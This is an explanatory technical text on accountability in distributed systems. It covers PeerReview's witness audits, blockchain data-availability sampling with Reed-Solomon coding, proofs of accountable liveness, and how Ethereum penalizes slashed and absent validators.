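Under the second completeness promise, the witnesses may catch an accomplice instead of the node that first broke the protocol. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a client that makes a second request before releasing what it already holds, and a server that conceals the violation.

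Suppose C holds 5 of B's 10 units and asks for 3 more, which the protocol forbids. B is colluding with C and grants them. A then asks for 2 units and gets them. A can't detect the violation, because B had 2 units left. But B's grant to A carries B's authenticator, which commits B to everything it has logged so far, including C's forbidden request. A passes the authenticator to B's witnesses, and they ask B for its log.

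If B hands over the true log, the witnesses find C's second request in it, signed by C, and C's witnesses can expose C. If B refuses, every correct node ends up suspecting B. If B hands over a log without C's request, the hashes don't match the authenticator that A received, and the witnesses expose B. In the last two cases C may escape, because the witnesses cannot force B to hand over the true log.

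The general proof applies the same argument to a longer chain. The witnesses start from the correct node and trace back one message at a time. Each node either hands over a log that leads to the next node or gets caught. Correct nodes always cooperate, so the search can only stop at a faulty one.

B can also leave C's second request out of its log from the start. The history behind A's grant then does not include the request, so the request is not observable and the promise does not apply. Haeberlen and colleagues see little practical loss in this, since two nodes do no visible harm to correct nodes if they behave toward every one of them as a correct node would.

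### When all the witnesses are faulty

The completeness guarantees fail if B and all its witnesses are faulty, because the witnesses can withhold A's challenge. A will still suspect B, but C will never learn of the challenge. Faulty witnesses cannot make C suspect a correct B, because C checks every challenge and proof itself.

Guarding against this case with certainty takes a lot of network traffic. If up to a tenth of 1,000 nodes may be faulty, each node needs 100 witnesses. Haeberlen and colleagues found that five witnesses per node raised the average traffic of a node in ePOST, their test email system, from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Part of that traffic grows with the square of the number of witnesses. They estimated that home broadband connections of the time, with 512 kilobits per second of upload capacity, could support 13 witnesses per node, and so a system of about 130 nodes.

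A small risk makes the scheme much cheaper. If a fraction φ of the nodes is faulty and each node has w randomly chosen witnesses, the chance that a given node's witnesses are all faulty is φ^w. The chance that this happens to at least one of N nodes is

1 − (1 − φ^w)^N

If a tenth of 1,000 nodes are faulty and each node has nine randomly chosen witnesses, the probability that at least one node has only faulty witnesses is about one in a million. Nine witnesses therefore give nearly the same protection as a hundred. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that ePOST could grow to more than 10,000 nodes if it used small witness sets and witnesses forwarded only a random selection of authenticators.

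The calculation assumes that witnesses are chosen at random. In a peer-to-peer system, a node's witnesses are the nodes whose identifiers are closest to its own, so nodes must not be able to choose their identifiers. Otherwise, colluders could arrange to be each other's witnesses. Nodes also join and leave the system, and if B's last correct witness leaves before a replacement takes over, B could split its log in two unnoticed.

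### Answering the witnesses and neglecting the clients

A node can also follow every rule of the challenge protocol and still give bad service. B may ignore each of A's requests until the witnesses forward it, and then acknowledge it promptly. A always gets what it requested, but late and only through the witnesses. B is never detectably ignorant, because it always acknowledges in the end. No record of this behaviour builds up either, because nodes may delete a challenge once they have a valid answer to it.

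Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a system that streams media to 100 clients, which pass the content on to one another. Each client had two witnesses. One client was a freeloader that tried to receive the stream without forwarding it. When it refused to forward anything, PeerReview exposed it and the other clients stopped sending it content. When it forwarded content only after its witnesses challenged it, it still received most of the stream in time. But it had to send more traffic than an honest client, because it ended up forwarding everything and also had to answer constant challenges.

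This is a good deterrent for a node that wants to save bandwidth, but it does not deter a node that is willing to use bandwidth to make trouble for A.

### Data that turns up after the alarm

A node that answers only when challenged does more damage when delay is the goal. Blockchain researchers have studied this case closely. In a blockchain, full nodes download each new block of transactions and check it. Light clients, such as phones, download only its header, a short summary that includes a hash committing the producer to the whole block. If a full node finds an invalid transaction, it can send the light clients a fraud proof, which contains only that transaction and the data needed to check it.

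A dishonest producer can prevent a fraud proof by publishing the header and withholding the part of the block that contains the fraud, such as a transaction that creates money out of nothing. Full nodes will not accept the block, but they cannot write a fraud proof about data they don't have. *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin, 2018) points out that the producer could release the data long afterwards, which would invalidate the block and undo transactions that others had built on it. A light client that receives no fraud proof cannot tell whether the block is valid or nobody has been able to check it, as *Information Dispersal with Provable Retrievability for Rollups* (2021) explains.

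Full nodes can raise an alarm when data is missing, but a node that looks into the alarm later may be unable to tell whether to blame the producer or the node that raised it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described this problem in a note on data availability, and Feist (2019) sets it out in *Primer on data availability checks*. In one case, a producer publishes a header at 10:00 but holds back some data, an honest full node raises the alarm at 10:05, and the producer releases the data at 10:06. In another, the producer publishes everything at 10:00, and a dishonest node raises a false alarm at 10:05. A node that looks into the alarm at 10:10 finds all the data in place in both cases.

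Any rule about fines and rewards therefore gives the wrong result on one of the two mornings. If the system fines whoever raises an alarm over data that turns out to be there, a dishonest producer can ruin honest nodes by withholding data and then releasing it. If the system rewards them, dishonest nodes can collect rewards for false alarms. Fining the producer would punish an honest producer on the second morning. If there are no fines or rewards, an attacker can keep raising false alarms and make light clients download every block in question, which defeats the purpose of being a light client. Feist concludes that the system can punish neither side and that adding such alarms makes this flooding possible.

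When B answers a challenge, PeerReview cannot tell whether B had been withholding the answer or A made a false challenge, so it clears B and does not penalize A. This works because B can end a false challenge with one answer, while an open challenge leaves B under suspicion from the other nodes. It works less well if B has already benefited from the delay, because once B answers, PeerReview treats it like a node that never withheld anything.

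### Sampling in place of blame

The blockchain researchers stopped trying to identify who withheld the data and had each light client test whether the data is there. The client asks for a few randomly chosen pieces of the block and accepts the block only if it gets them all, so it needs no alarm and does not have to decide whom to believe.

Sampling the plain block would rarely detect a small omission. Feist notes that 100 missing bytes in a 10-megabyte block can hide a fraudulent transaction. If the block is split into 256-byte pieces and one is missing, a client that requests 100 pieces has about a 1 in 400 chance of requesting the missing one.

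Erasure coding makes small gaps harmless. It adds redundant pieces to the data so that any sufficiently large share of the pieces is enough to rebuild the whole. The standard method, Reed-Solomon coding, can be shown with a straight line. Take a block of two numbers, 3 and 5, and treat them as the heights of a line at positions 0 and 1. The line is 3 + 2x, and at positions 2 and 3 its height is 7 and 9. The producer publishes all four numbers. Since any two points determine a line, anyone with two of the four can work out the others. To hide the 5, the producer would have to hold back three of the four numbers. (Real systems do the arithmetic in a finite set of numbers, so that the values cannot grow without limit.)

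With n pieces, the line becomes a curve that any n points determine, and the producer must publish 2n points. To hide even one piece, it has to withhold more than half of them. Each random request then has at least an even chance of asking for a withheld point, and Feist puts the chance that 100 requests all miss the withheld points at about 10^-30.

The producer can also fill the redundant half with rubbish, so that the pieces do not lie on one curve and nobody can rebuild the block. A full node can prove this, but the proof has to include as much data as the original block. Al-Bassam and colleagues therefore arrange the pieces in a square and code every row and column separately, so that a proof needs only one bad row or column. However, this layout lets the producer hide data by withholding only about a quarter of the pieces.

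For example, a block of 1,024 pieces forms a square of 32 rows and 32 columns. Coding extends it to 64 by 64, or 4,096 pieces, and the producer has to withhold at least 33 × 33 = 1,089 of them to make anything unrecoverable. A client that samples three pieces then has about a 60 percent chance of finding one missing, and a client that samples 15 has about a 99 percent chance. At 256 bytes each, 15 pieces total less than 4 kilobytes, while the whole block is 262 kilobytes. The client also downloads some hashes to check that the pieces belong to the block. The chance of detection hardly depends on the size of the block, so sampling saves more downloading as blocks grow.

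Sampling suits data whose hash is already public. It would not help A, because B never wrote the acknowledgement, so there is no public hash of it and there are no pieces to request.

### What sampling assumes

A producer can cheat a sampler much as the freeloader treated its neighbours, by supplying only what the sampler requests. A post in the forum thread *Erasure coding (Reed-Solomon) for Plasma data availability* gives the example of a client that samples three pieces and receives all three while the rest of the block stays hidden. Honest clients can counter this by sharing the pieces they receive, so that with enough clients they can together rebuild the whole block. For the block of 1,024 pieces, Al-Bassam and colleagues calculate that 280 clients taking 20 samples each have a more than 99 percent chance of collecting enough pieces to do so. With 10 samples each, it takes 561 clients.

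Even with enough clients, the producer can mislead the first few by answering every request until the block is almost recoverable and then stopping. Later clients see their requests fail and reject the block, but the early ones have already accepted it. To prevent this, Al-Bassam and colleagues assume that clients can send each request anonymously and that the requests arrive in random order. The producer then cannot favour particular clients, so its refusals are equally likely to affect any of them.

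Without anonymity, the scheme protects the group better than it protects any one member. *das fork choice*, a design note for Ethereum, relies on this kind of collective guarantee. If less than half of the data is available, at most a small fraction of the honest validators, the nodes that vote on blocks, will ever believe that it is available, so the rest will not vote for the block. PeerDAS, Ethereum's specification for sampling, has nodes download only a subset of the data and uses the simpler one-dimensional coding.

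Al-Bassam and colleagues also assume that at least one honest full node will rebuild the block, check it and send out fraud proofs, and that every light client is connected to an honest full node. Finally, they assume a known maximum delay for messages. A client that has received all its samples waits for twice that delay and accepts the block if no proof of bad coding has arrived by then. PeerReview does not assume such a limit. In a network without one, the proof might still be on its way when the client accepts the block.

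## When can silence be proved?

Suppose the network delivers every message within one minute and all the nodes know this. Researchers call such a network synchronous. Client A asks server B for 8 units at 10:00. The request reaches B by 10:01, and if B is correct, its acknowledgement reaches A by 10:02. If A has received nothing by then, the network can't be the cause, so A knows that B is faulty.

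C has less evidence than A because it did not observe the exchange. A's signed request doesn't prove that A sent it at 10:00 or that no acknowledgement came back. If C sends the request to B itself and B answers at 10:30, that answer doesn't show what happened at 10:02, so C still has only A's claim.

Statements from several watchers are stronger evidence than a statement from one. Suppose A sends its request through five watchers, at most two of them faulty. Each is meant to forward the request to B and sign a statement if no acknowledgement arrives in time. Any three statements must include one from a correct watcher, so C can rely on them, whereas two could both be false. If B ignored everybody, the three correct watchers will sign, which gives C enough statements. With four watchers, two of them faulty, C still needs three statements but may get only two, because the faulty watchers can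 refuse to sign. In general, tolerating f faulty watchers requires f + 1 statements and at least 2f + 1 watchers, so more than half of the watchers must be correct.

### When half the watchers may lie

The difficulty is serious for proof-of-stake blockchains, whose validators put down a deposit that they lose for proven misbehaviour. A node that joins later must be able to work out from the records who deserved to lose a deposit. Tas, Yu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Babylon* that no such blockchain can identify the culprits behind a stall without an outside source of trust, even if the network is synchronous and the set of validators never changes.

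Suppose a protocol with 300 validators needs 201 votes to confirm a block. If 150 faulty validators stop talking to the other 150, neither half can confirm anything. The correct validators' records show the faulty half as silent, and the faulty validators can produce mirror-image records by running the protocol among themselves. A newcomer who collects both sets cannot tell which half is faulty, because any procedure that identifies a validator in one half as faulty would also do so if that half were the correct one. The validators who were there know which half went silent but cannot prove it to the newcomer.

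The general proof uses more than two groups when the protocol can tolerate more absent validators. The chance of blaming a correct validator may then be as low as 1/n, where n is the number of validators, but that is still too high for a proof. Ethereum's inactivity leak, which penalizes absent validators, can be exploited in the same way.

Tas and colleagues restore accountability with a public noticeboard, a separate blockchain that Bitcoin's miners maintain and that timestamps whatever nodes post. When the main chain stalls, a node posts a complaint, and the validators must then post their next proposals and votes on the noticeboard. Those whose messages do not appear within a set number of blocks can lose their deposits. A newcomer can read the noticeboard and see which validators failed to post. If a stall goes on long enough, more than a third of the validators become punishable, unless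 somebody has broken the noticeboard's security. The scheme needs a synchronous network and at least one correct node, but it sets no limit on the number of faulty validators because it relies on the miners instead.

The noticeboard's miners also have to check that the data behind each posted hash is public. Bitcoin's miners do not, and Bitcoin has little room for the data itself. *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (Tas, Tse and colleagues, 2022) proves that if half or more of the validators are faulty, no protocol that can identify culprits after a disagreement can also guarantee progress, unless the validators write about half of their input data to the timestamping service. For 300 validators with a megabyte each, that is about 150 megabytes. If the validators post only hashes, the faulty half can keep its blocks hidden, publish them later and claim that the other half's blocks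 were the hidden ones.

### A network that is slow only some of the time

Even with a correct majority, a fixed time limit is a risky basis for proof. If the limit is one minute, a message that takes 61 seconds makes a correct B look faulty. A limit of a day would be safer, but a protocol that waited a day for every missing message would be too slow to be useful.

*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) uses a short, known limit on message delay, Δ, to run the protocol and a much weaker assumption to assign blame. It divides time into equal periods. A period is synchronous if messages arrive within Δ throughout it, and asynchronous otherwise. In any sufficiently long window of consecutive periods, at most a fraction x may be asynchronous. An adversary chooses which ones, and nobody else is told. The network is always synchronous if x = 0, while x = 1 allows it to be slow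 for any length of time as long as it eventually becomes synchronous.

They consider the assumption plausible with Δ in seconds, x in the tens of percent and a window of tens of hours, since internet outages longer than a few hours are very rare. In such a network every message arrives within one window, so a protocol could use the window as its time limit. But its decisions would take tens of hours, and correct nodes might disagree if the assumption failed. Their own protocol confirms transactions quickly when the network is good. As long as fewer than a third of the nodes are faulty, it also never lets correct nodes disagree, however slow the network is.

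Their definitions, for 300 nodes, are as follows:

- A stall occurs when every correct node received some transaction at least one window ago and more than 99 correct nodes have still not confirmed it. The number 99 is the most faulty nodes the protocol can tolerate while still making progress.
- A certificate of guilt against B is a message that no node could ever obtain if B were correct, the network kept to the limit x, and the number of faulty nodes stayed within a fixed limit L.
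- A protocol has accountable liveness if, with high probability, every stall leads some correct node to broadcast a certificate against at least a guaranteed number of nodes.

Lewis-Pye and colleagues prove that this is possible if and only if x is below 1/2 and fewer than half the nodes are faulty. They give a working procedure for the possible case, and their impossibility results apply to protocols that tolerate as many faults as theory allows. If fewer than a third of the nodes are faulty, the protocol doesn't stall, so no proof is needed.

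### Blaming nodes for missing votes

Lewis-Pye and colleagues' protocol is a version of Tendermint. In each round, a randomly chosen leader proposes a block and the nodes vote on it twice. With 300 nodes, 201 votes at both stages confirm the block. The protocol adds a third vote, which a node casts if every transaction it knew of at the start of the round is now confirmed. No decision depends on this vote, but an alarm goes off if no round in a whole window collects 201 third votes.

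Each node also continuously signs and broadcasts a record of the messages it has received and when. Other nodes can use W's record to work out what B should have sent, because correct nodes pass on everything they receive. In a synchronous period, a message that W has at a given moment reaches everyone within Δ. A message that W does not have had reached no correct node Δ earlier. W's record blames B in three cases, with all times counted from the start of the round:

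| Vote that B owes | Due at | What W must have seen | W blames B if the vote is missing at |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | 4Δ | A valid proposal by 3Δ, and by Δ nothing that would excuse B | 5Δ |
| Second vote | 7Δ | 201 first votes by 6Δ | 8Δ |
| Third vote | 10Δ | By 9Δ, confirmation of every transaction W held early in the round | 11Δ |

Suppose Δ is two seconds. W has a valid proposal six seconds into the round, so B has it by second 8, when the first vote is due. B may refuse to vote if an earlier round bound it to another block, but W would have received evidence of that by second 2, and it has none. B's vote should therefore reach W by second 10. If it hasn't, W records B as at fault.

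In a synchronous round, no correct node blames another correct node in its record, because correct nodes send every vote they owe and the votes arrive on time. If the leader is also correct and its block still fails, all correct nodes blame the same 100 or more nodes. Suppose a correct node Q has not confirmed the block at 9Δ. Q has at most 200 votes at one of the two stages, so at least 100 are missing. If any correct node had held one of those missing votes at 8Δ, it would have passed it on and Q would have it. So all the correct nodes are missing the same votes.

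A faulty leader can avoid this by proposing nothing, since no node is then required to vote. The procedure therefore treats several consecutive rounds as one group. If fewer than half the nodes are faulty, the chance that six randomly chosen leaders in a row are all faulty is less than 1 in 64.

Faulty nodes can also put anything they like in their own records, so the procedure marks a node in a group only if at least n − L nodes blame it there in their records. With L = 120, that is 180 of the 300 nodes. The 120 faulty nodes are too few to reach this threshold by themselves, while the 180 correct nodes are enough.

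### Which groups to believe

A group is good if the network was synchronous throughout it and at least one of its leaders was correct. During a stall, the procedure marks at least 100 faulty nodes and no correct ones in every good group. In a bad group, it may mark any node. Nobody can tell directly which groups are good.

Suppose a window has 100 groups and at most 49 of them are bad. A rule that convicts every node marked in more than 49 groups would never convict a correct node, because correct nodes can be marked only in bad groups, but faulty nodes can escape it. Only 100 of them need to be silent at a time, so 120 faulty nodes can take turns, each voting normally in one group out of six. Each then gets about 43 marks in the 51 good groups. In the 49 bad groups, all the faulty nodes vote normally while the network cuts off 100 correct nodes, which are marked instead. No faulty node has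 more than 49 marks, so the rule convicts nobody.

Lewis-Pye and colleagues remove misleading groups by comparing who has marks in each. Any two good groups have at least 100 marked nodes each, all from the same 120 faulty ones, so at least 80 nodes must have marks in both. The rule has three steps:

1. Link two groups if at least 80 nodes have marks in both.
2. Keep a group if it has at least 100 marked nodes and links to more than 49 other groups.
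3. Convict every node that has marks in more than 49 percent of the groups kept.

The 49 bad groups in the example share no marked nodes with the good ones. They can link only to each other, so each has at most 48 links and the rule drops them. The 51 good groups each link to the other 50, so the rule keeps them. Every faulty node has about 43 marks in those 51 groups, well over the 25 needed, so the rule convicts all 120.

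The rule is sound, meaning that it never convicts a correct node, for the following reasons:

- Every good group links to all the other good groups, so the rule keeps every one of them.
- The rule can therefore drop only bad groups, and these make up at most 49 percent of the groups it keeps.
- A correct node has marks only in bad groups, so it cannot have marks in more than 49 percent of the groups kept.

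The rule is also complete, meaning it always convicts at least one node after a stall. Each bad group that survives has more than 49 links, and there are at most 48 other bad groups, so it must link to a good one. All the marked nodes in a good group are faulty, so at least 80 faulty nodes also have marks in the bad group. The faulty nodes then have too many marks in total for all of them to stay below the threshold.

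Every correct node applies the rule to the records it holds and signs an accusation against each node the rule identifies. Accusations from more than half the nodes make up the certificate. Faulty nodes may send different records to different nodes, but according to Lewis-Pye and colleagues this can only add to the nodes that a correct node accuses. Every correct node still accuses all the nodes that the rule would identify from the correct nodes' records alone. Records take up to one window to spread and accusations take up to another, so the certificate is ready within two windows of the stall.

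### How many culprits the rule finds

The marks also give the number of nodes that the rule is certain to convict. With n = 300, L = 120 and x = 0.1, and leaving aside for now the few groups in which every leader was faulty, at least 90 percent of the groups kept are good and have at least 100 marked faulty nodes each. The rest have at least 80 each, so the average is at least 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98 per group.

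Let c be the number of faulty nodes that the rule convicts. A convicted node can have a mark in every group, but a node that escapes has marks in at most a tenth of them. So

c + 0.1 × (120 − c) ≥ 98

which gives c ≥ 95.6, or at least 96 nodes. The general formula in the paper is

L − ⌊(1 + x)(L − n/3) / (1 − x)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For x = 0.1 it gives 120 − ⌊1.1 × 20 / 0.9⌋ = 120 − 24 = 96. For x = 1/3 it gives 120 − 40 = 80.

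| Share of time that may be asynchronous | Nodes the rule is sure to convict | Most that any procedure can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 96 | 98 |
| 1/3 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.49 | 62 | 80 |

The last column gives upper bounds that Lewis-Pye and colleagues prove for this protocol under any method of assigning blame. No method can guarantee more than 100 convictions, because 100 silent nodes can stall the protocol while the other 20 faulty nodes behave perfectly.

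The bound of 80 at x = 1/3 comes from a case where the same silence has three possible explanations. Suppose 80 nodes crash for the whole window, and three teams of 20 are each out of contact for a different third of it. At every moment 100 nodes are missing, so the protocol stalls. The network has cut off one team, while the other two are faulty and act as if they were cut off. There are then 80 + 40 = 120 faulty nodes, and the network is asynchronous for a third of the time, both within the limits. Any of the three teams could be the correct one, and the remaining nodes would receive the same messages at the same times in each case. A procedure that names 81 nodes must name one besides the 80 that crashed, and that node is correct in at least one of the three cases.

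The bound also holds for other well-known protocols, such as PBFT and HotStuff, that make no progress while a third of the nodes are out of contact in every round. Lewis-Pye and colleagues conjecture that it holds for all protocols.

Groups whose leaders are all faulty slightly lower the number of convictions and lengthen the window. Suppose Δ is one second, so a round takes 12 seconds and a group of six rounds takes 72. If the chance that more than 5 percent of the groups have only faulty leaders must be at most one in a million, the paper's formula gives a window of about 1,660 groups, or about 33 hours. The 5 percent has to be added to x, which reduces the guaranteed convictions at x = 0.1 from 96 to 93. The certificate may take another 66 hours after the stall.

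### Why a network that is slow half the time defeats proof

Once x reaches 1/2, no method of assigning blame works. Divide the 300 nodes into three groups of 100, called P, Q and R. In the first half of the window, P and R are in contact and neither hears from Q. In the second half, Q and R are in contact and neither hears from P. There are never more than 200 votes, so the protocol confirms nothing.

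Q may be faulty, having stayed silent in the first half of the window while the network was fine, before the network cut P off in the second half. Or P may be faulty, having chosen to be silent in the second half after the network cut Q off in the first. The nodes receive the same messages at the same times in both cases, so a certificate against a member of Q in the first case would also convict it in the second, where it is correct. Both explanations require the network to be asynchronous for half the window, so neither is possible if everyone knows that x, the asynchronous part of the window, is smaller than that.

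The limit on faulty nodes rests on the same kind of argument as the result in *Babylon*. If half the nodes fall silent and the others can produce a certificate against them, a faulty half could produce the same certificate against a correct half. Lewis-Pye and colleagues prove this limit even for a network that is always synchronous.

### A certificate made of absences

The certificate against B consists of many signed accusations, which rest on signed records of what did not arrive. A newcomer can accept it only by assuming that fewer than half the nodes were faulty and that the network kept to the limit x. If 151 of the 300 nodes are faulty, they can sign a certificate against any node.

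A severe enough network failure can also produce certificates against correct nodes. If a cable fault cuts off 100 correct nodes for an entire window, the other 200 cannot confirm anything, and in their records they accuse the missing 100 in every group. The rule keeps all the groups, and 200 accusations are more than enough for certificates against all 100. The certificates would not show that the network was at fault.

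Two contradictory signatures prove a fault without either assumption. Lewis-Pye and colleagues point out that suitable protocols can produce such proof after a disagreement even when all but two of the nodes are faulty. The definition of a proof of guilt in *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* therefore covers every possible execution, while the one in *Accountable Liveness* covers only executions within the limits on x and on the number of faulty nodes.

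The Tendermint survey *SoK* treats a stronger timing assumption as necessary for attributing a stall. It also reports that a scheme that pays nodes for taking part can be fair at all times only if the network is synchronous, because fair payment also requires telling silent nodes from delayed ones. *SoK* describes trusted hardware that prevents a node from signing two conflicting messages in the same step, but a node with this hardware can still stay silent.

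According to the survey, the result improves accountability but reduces speed. A round always lasts 12Δ, while ordinary Tendermint moves on as soon as enough votes arrive. In one test of ordinary Tendermint, with 128 validators around the world, a block took about 2.5 seconds. Broadcasting everyone's records also adds traffic, and Lewis-Pye and colleagues leave reducing it to later work. Their bounds are stated in numbers of nodes, so they apply to a blockchain that weights votes by deposit only if all the deposits are equal.

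According to *SoK*, nobody has yet extended the method to blocks of limited size. The alarm works as intended only if a correct leader can fit all waiting transactions into its block. During a long backlog, correct nodes never see all their transactions confirmed within a round, so they withhold the third vote and the alarm goes off while the chain is still making progress. *SoK* suggests that a node cast its third vote if every transaction past its deadline has been confirmed, even if newer ones are still waiting.

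## What should follow when a node is suspected but never proved faulty?

Server B can ignore client A's request for months without anyone holding proof against it, unless the network is fast more than half the time and most nodes are correct. The other nodes still have to decide whether to deal with B, how long to remember the unanswered challenge and whether to penalize B. Whatever they decide also applies to correct nodes that have lost their connection.

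### Isolation, log deletion and revocation

PeerReview isolates suspected nodes. Correct nodes refuse to deal with them, so B gets no service and no customers until it answers. This does a correct node little harm beyond the outage itself, since it could not deal with anyone while its connection was down and can answer the open challenges in a few messages once it is back. A node that has lost its log in a disk failure is worse off, because it can never supply the entries needed to answer an audit challenge.

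A suspected node's isolation can also end without anyone learning whether it was faulty. Logs cannot grow forever, so Haeberlen and colleagues let each node delete entries older than a fixed retention period. After that period, a suspect may become trusted again. An exposed node stays exposed, since anyone can check the proof against it without the log. Haeberlen and colleagues advise keeping entries for months, much longer than outages normally last, because evidence of a fault may surface late.

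They argue that an attacker gains little from the amnesty, since it has to stay silent for nearly the whole retention period after each fault. Whether that deters an attacker depends on how much the fault earns. If B earns 1 coin a day and the retention period is 90 days, B gives up about 90 coins by staying silent, so it would lose money on a fault that brought in 40 coins but profit from one that brought in 500.

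Haeberlen and colleagues leave the last resort to a human operator, who can occasionally look for nodes that have long been suspected and permanently revoke their certificates or refuse to renew them. A certificate ties a node's key to its identity. Revoking or withholding certificates ends the amnesty, but it is also the only measure in PeerReview that can permanently exclude a correct node on suspicion alone. Unlike the protocol, the operator can call the node's owner and ask what happened.

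### Why refusing pays

Witness W asks B for the stretch of log that contains the early grant of 8 units. Suppose exposure costs a node 100 coins and suspicion costs 10. B will refuse because it loses less that way, and so will every other faulty node whose log would expose it, so the audits will produce suspicions and hardly any proofs. Raising the cost of suspicion to 100 removes the advantage of refusing, but then a correct node loses 100 coins if a broken cable keeps it from answering.

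A penalty that grows with time is fairer, because most correct nodes come back. It has to reach 100 before the retention period ends, or B can still profit by waiting. Here are two schedules that do so over 90 days:

| Days without an answer | Equal amount every day | Growing with the square of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 33 | 11 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 |

Under either schedule, a node that refuses to respond for 90 days loses as much as an exposed node. The squared schedule penalizes short outages much less, though a correct node that is offline for a month still loses 11 coins. It also reduces the penalty for a faulty node that needs only a few days' delay, like the block producer that withholds data and releases it later.

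A penalty of 100 may be too small. If the missing entries cover loans worth 1,000 coins, B may have stolen all of the money or none of it, and W cannot tell which without the entries. To deter the worst case, the penalty for refusing would have to match the value at stake, which here is 1,000. An honest server that handled 1,000 coins and then lost its disk would owe the same amount, so among honest nodes the rule would fall hardest on those that do the most business.

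### How many suspects are innocent?

Suppose a system has 1,000 nodes, of which 10 are faulty and refuse to answer and another 30 are correct but offline. The witnesses then suspect 40 nodes, three quarters of which are correct. If each suspect pays a penalty of 100 coins, correct nodes pay 3,000 of the 4,000 coins collected.

Silence is still strong evidence here. Every faulty node is silent and only about 3 percent of correct ones are, so learning that a node is silent raises the chance that it is faulty from 1 percent to 25 percent. The chance rises no further because correct nodes far outnumber faulty ones.

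Waiting makes it more likely that a remaining suspect is faulty. If witnesses suspect 40 nodes, of which 10 are faulty and 30 are correct but offline, and 28 of the correct nodes reconnect within a week, then 10 of the 12 remaining suspects are faulty. A shared outage has the opposite effect. If a hosting company fails and takes another 300 correct nodes offline, the witnesses have 340 suspects, and only about 3 percent are faulty.

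The operators of a real system would not know these numbers. If a node never answers, they never find out whether it was hiding something, so they cannot learn from past suspicions how often those suspicions were correct.

### Contradiction and absence on Ethereum

Ethereum applies separate rules to proven faults and to silence. Each validator deposits at least 32 ETH, the chain's currency. If a validator signs two conflicting votes or proposes two different blocks for the same place in the chain, the protocol "slashes" it, destroying part of the deposit and forcing the validator out. *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's online reference eth2book, lists the offences. Each is a contradiction between signed messages, so validators are not slashed for being offline.

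Ethereum's *Electra -- The Beacon Chain* sets out the current penalties. A slashed validator immediately loses 1/4,096 of its balance, or about 0.008 ETH out of 32. Under the previous rule it lost 1/32, or 1 ETH. The Electra upgrade also raised the largest balance that counts for one validator to 2,048 ETH, on which the old rule would have taken 64 ETH at once and the new one takes half an ETH. (According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026), the next upgrade still had no date for the main network in late November 2026.)

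The slashed validator's money stays locked for about 36 days. Halfway through, the validator pays a second penalty equal to three times the share of all deposits slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing. If that share is 1 percent, it loses 3 percent of its balance, or 0.96 ETH out of 32. If the share is a third or more, it loses everything. Ethereum's *Serenity Design Rationale*, the designers' account of their choices, explains that a lone contradiction is probably an honest mistake, while many at once look like an attack.

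An offline validator normally loses about as much as it would have earned by voting. *Validated, staking on eth2* (Beekhuizen, 2020) notes that a validator online more than half the time still makes a net gain. According to the designers, a validator that is offline 1 percent of the time loses about 1.6 percent of its rewards.

A validator that errs alone and is slashed now loses only slightly more ETH than an honest one that is offline. During the 36 days, the protocol charges the slashed validator as though it were absent, which eth2book puts at up to 0.08 ETH if there are 500,000 validators. An honest validator that is offline for as long loses the same amount. The slashed validator therefore loses only about 0.008 ETH more, but is also forced to exit.

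Ethereum can be lenient about absent validators partly because they broadcast their votes. Anyone who holds two conflicting votes from the same validator can prove the fault, so the validator gains nothing by going offline afterwards. PeerReview's witnesses have to get a node's log from the node itself, so a faulty node can benefit from refusing to provide it.

The designers also worry that heavy penalties for absence would push honest operators to run backup machines, which can lead to signing conflicting blocks, the fault that the protocol most needs to prevent. In July 2019 a validator on Cosmos, another blockchain, lost part of its deposit this way because its operator's main and backup machines were running at once. If everyone kept such a backup, an attacker could split the network so that main machines voted for one block and backups for another. eth2book reports that, as far as anyone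 can determine, operators running one key on two machines caused every slashing on Ethereum except one.

### When too many validators are absent

If more than a third of the deposits belong to absent validators, the rest cannot finalize blocks (make them permanent). After four epochs without finality, about 26 minutes, Ethereum begins a process called the inactivity leak. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017), which introduced Ethereum's method of finalizing blocks, proposed the leak.

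eth2book's *Inactivity leak* gives the rule. Each validator has a score that rises by 4 for every epoch it misses and falls by 1 for every epoch in which it votes correctly and on time, with a floor of zero. In each epoch it loses

score × balance / (4 × 2^24)

A validator that is absent throughout has a score of 4t after t epochs and loses t × balance / 2^24 in epoch t, so its total loss grows roughly with the square of the time. According to the designers, it has lost 1 percent of its deposit after 2.6 days, 10 percent after 8.4 days and 50 percent after 21 days. The protocol ejects it at about that point.

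Suppose validators with 40 percent of the deposits go offline. The other 60 percent is short of the two thirds needed, so the absent deposits have to shrink from 40 to 30, because 60 out of 90 is two thirds. By the formula, this takes about two weeks and costs each absent validator a quarter of its deposit.

The score protects validators that are online most of the time. For a validator that votes in a share p of epochs, the score changes on average by 4(1 − p) − p = 4 − 5p per epoch. If p is 80 percent or more, the score stays near zero and the validator loses almost nothing to the leak. An earlier version charged all validators the same rising rate for each missed epoch, regardless of their record. Vitalik Buterin pointed out that if absent validators lost 40 percent, one that had struggled to stay online and performed 90 percent of its duties would still lose 4 percent, which was arguably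 unfair. A breakdown on a test network had also shown how hard it can be to keep a validator running when the network is badly disrupted.

The leak penalizes absent validators whatever the reason for their absence. *Accountable Liveness* classes it as a heuristic, unlike the paper's own certificates of guilt. Validators lose the most when many are absent together, although a shared outage makes each of them less likely to be at fault. The leak is meant to get the chain moving and to make being absent expensive when absence does the most harm. Beekhuizen adds that this gives operators a reason to avoid failing together, for example by not all renting machines from Amazon.

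Ethereum's inactivity leak can split the network permanently. If the network breaks into two parts for weeks, each part will drain the other's deposits and continue alone. eth2book describes this as an accepted outcome when nobody can fix a problem within a few weeks. The main network first entered the leak on 12 May 2023, when finality was delayed for nine epochs.

### Silence that somebody else caused

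A validator may also look absent because others suppress its votes. In *The governance / fairness tradeoff in Casper*, a forum post, Buterin considers an attacker who controls at least half the validators and keeps everyone else's votes out of the chain. From inside the protocol, the victims look the same as validators that are offline through their own fault.

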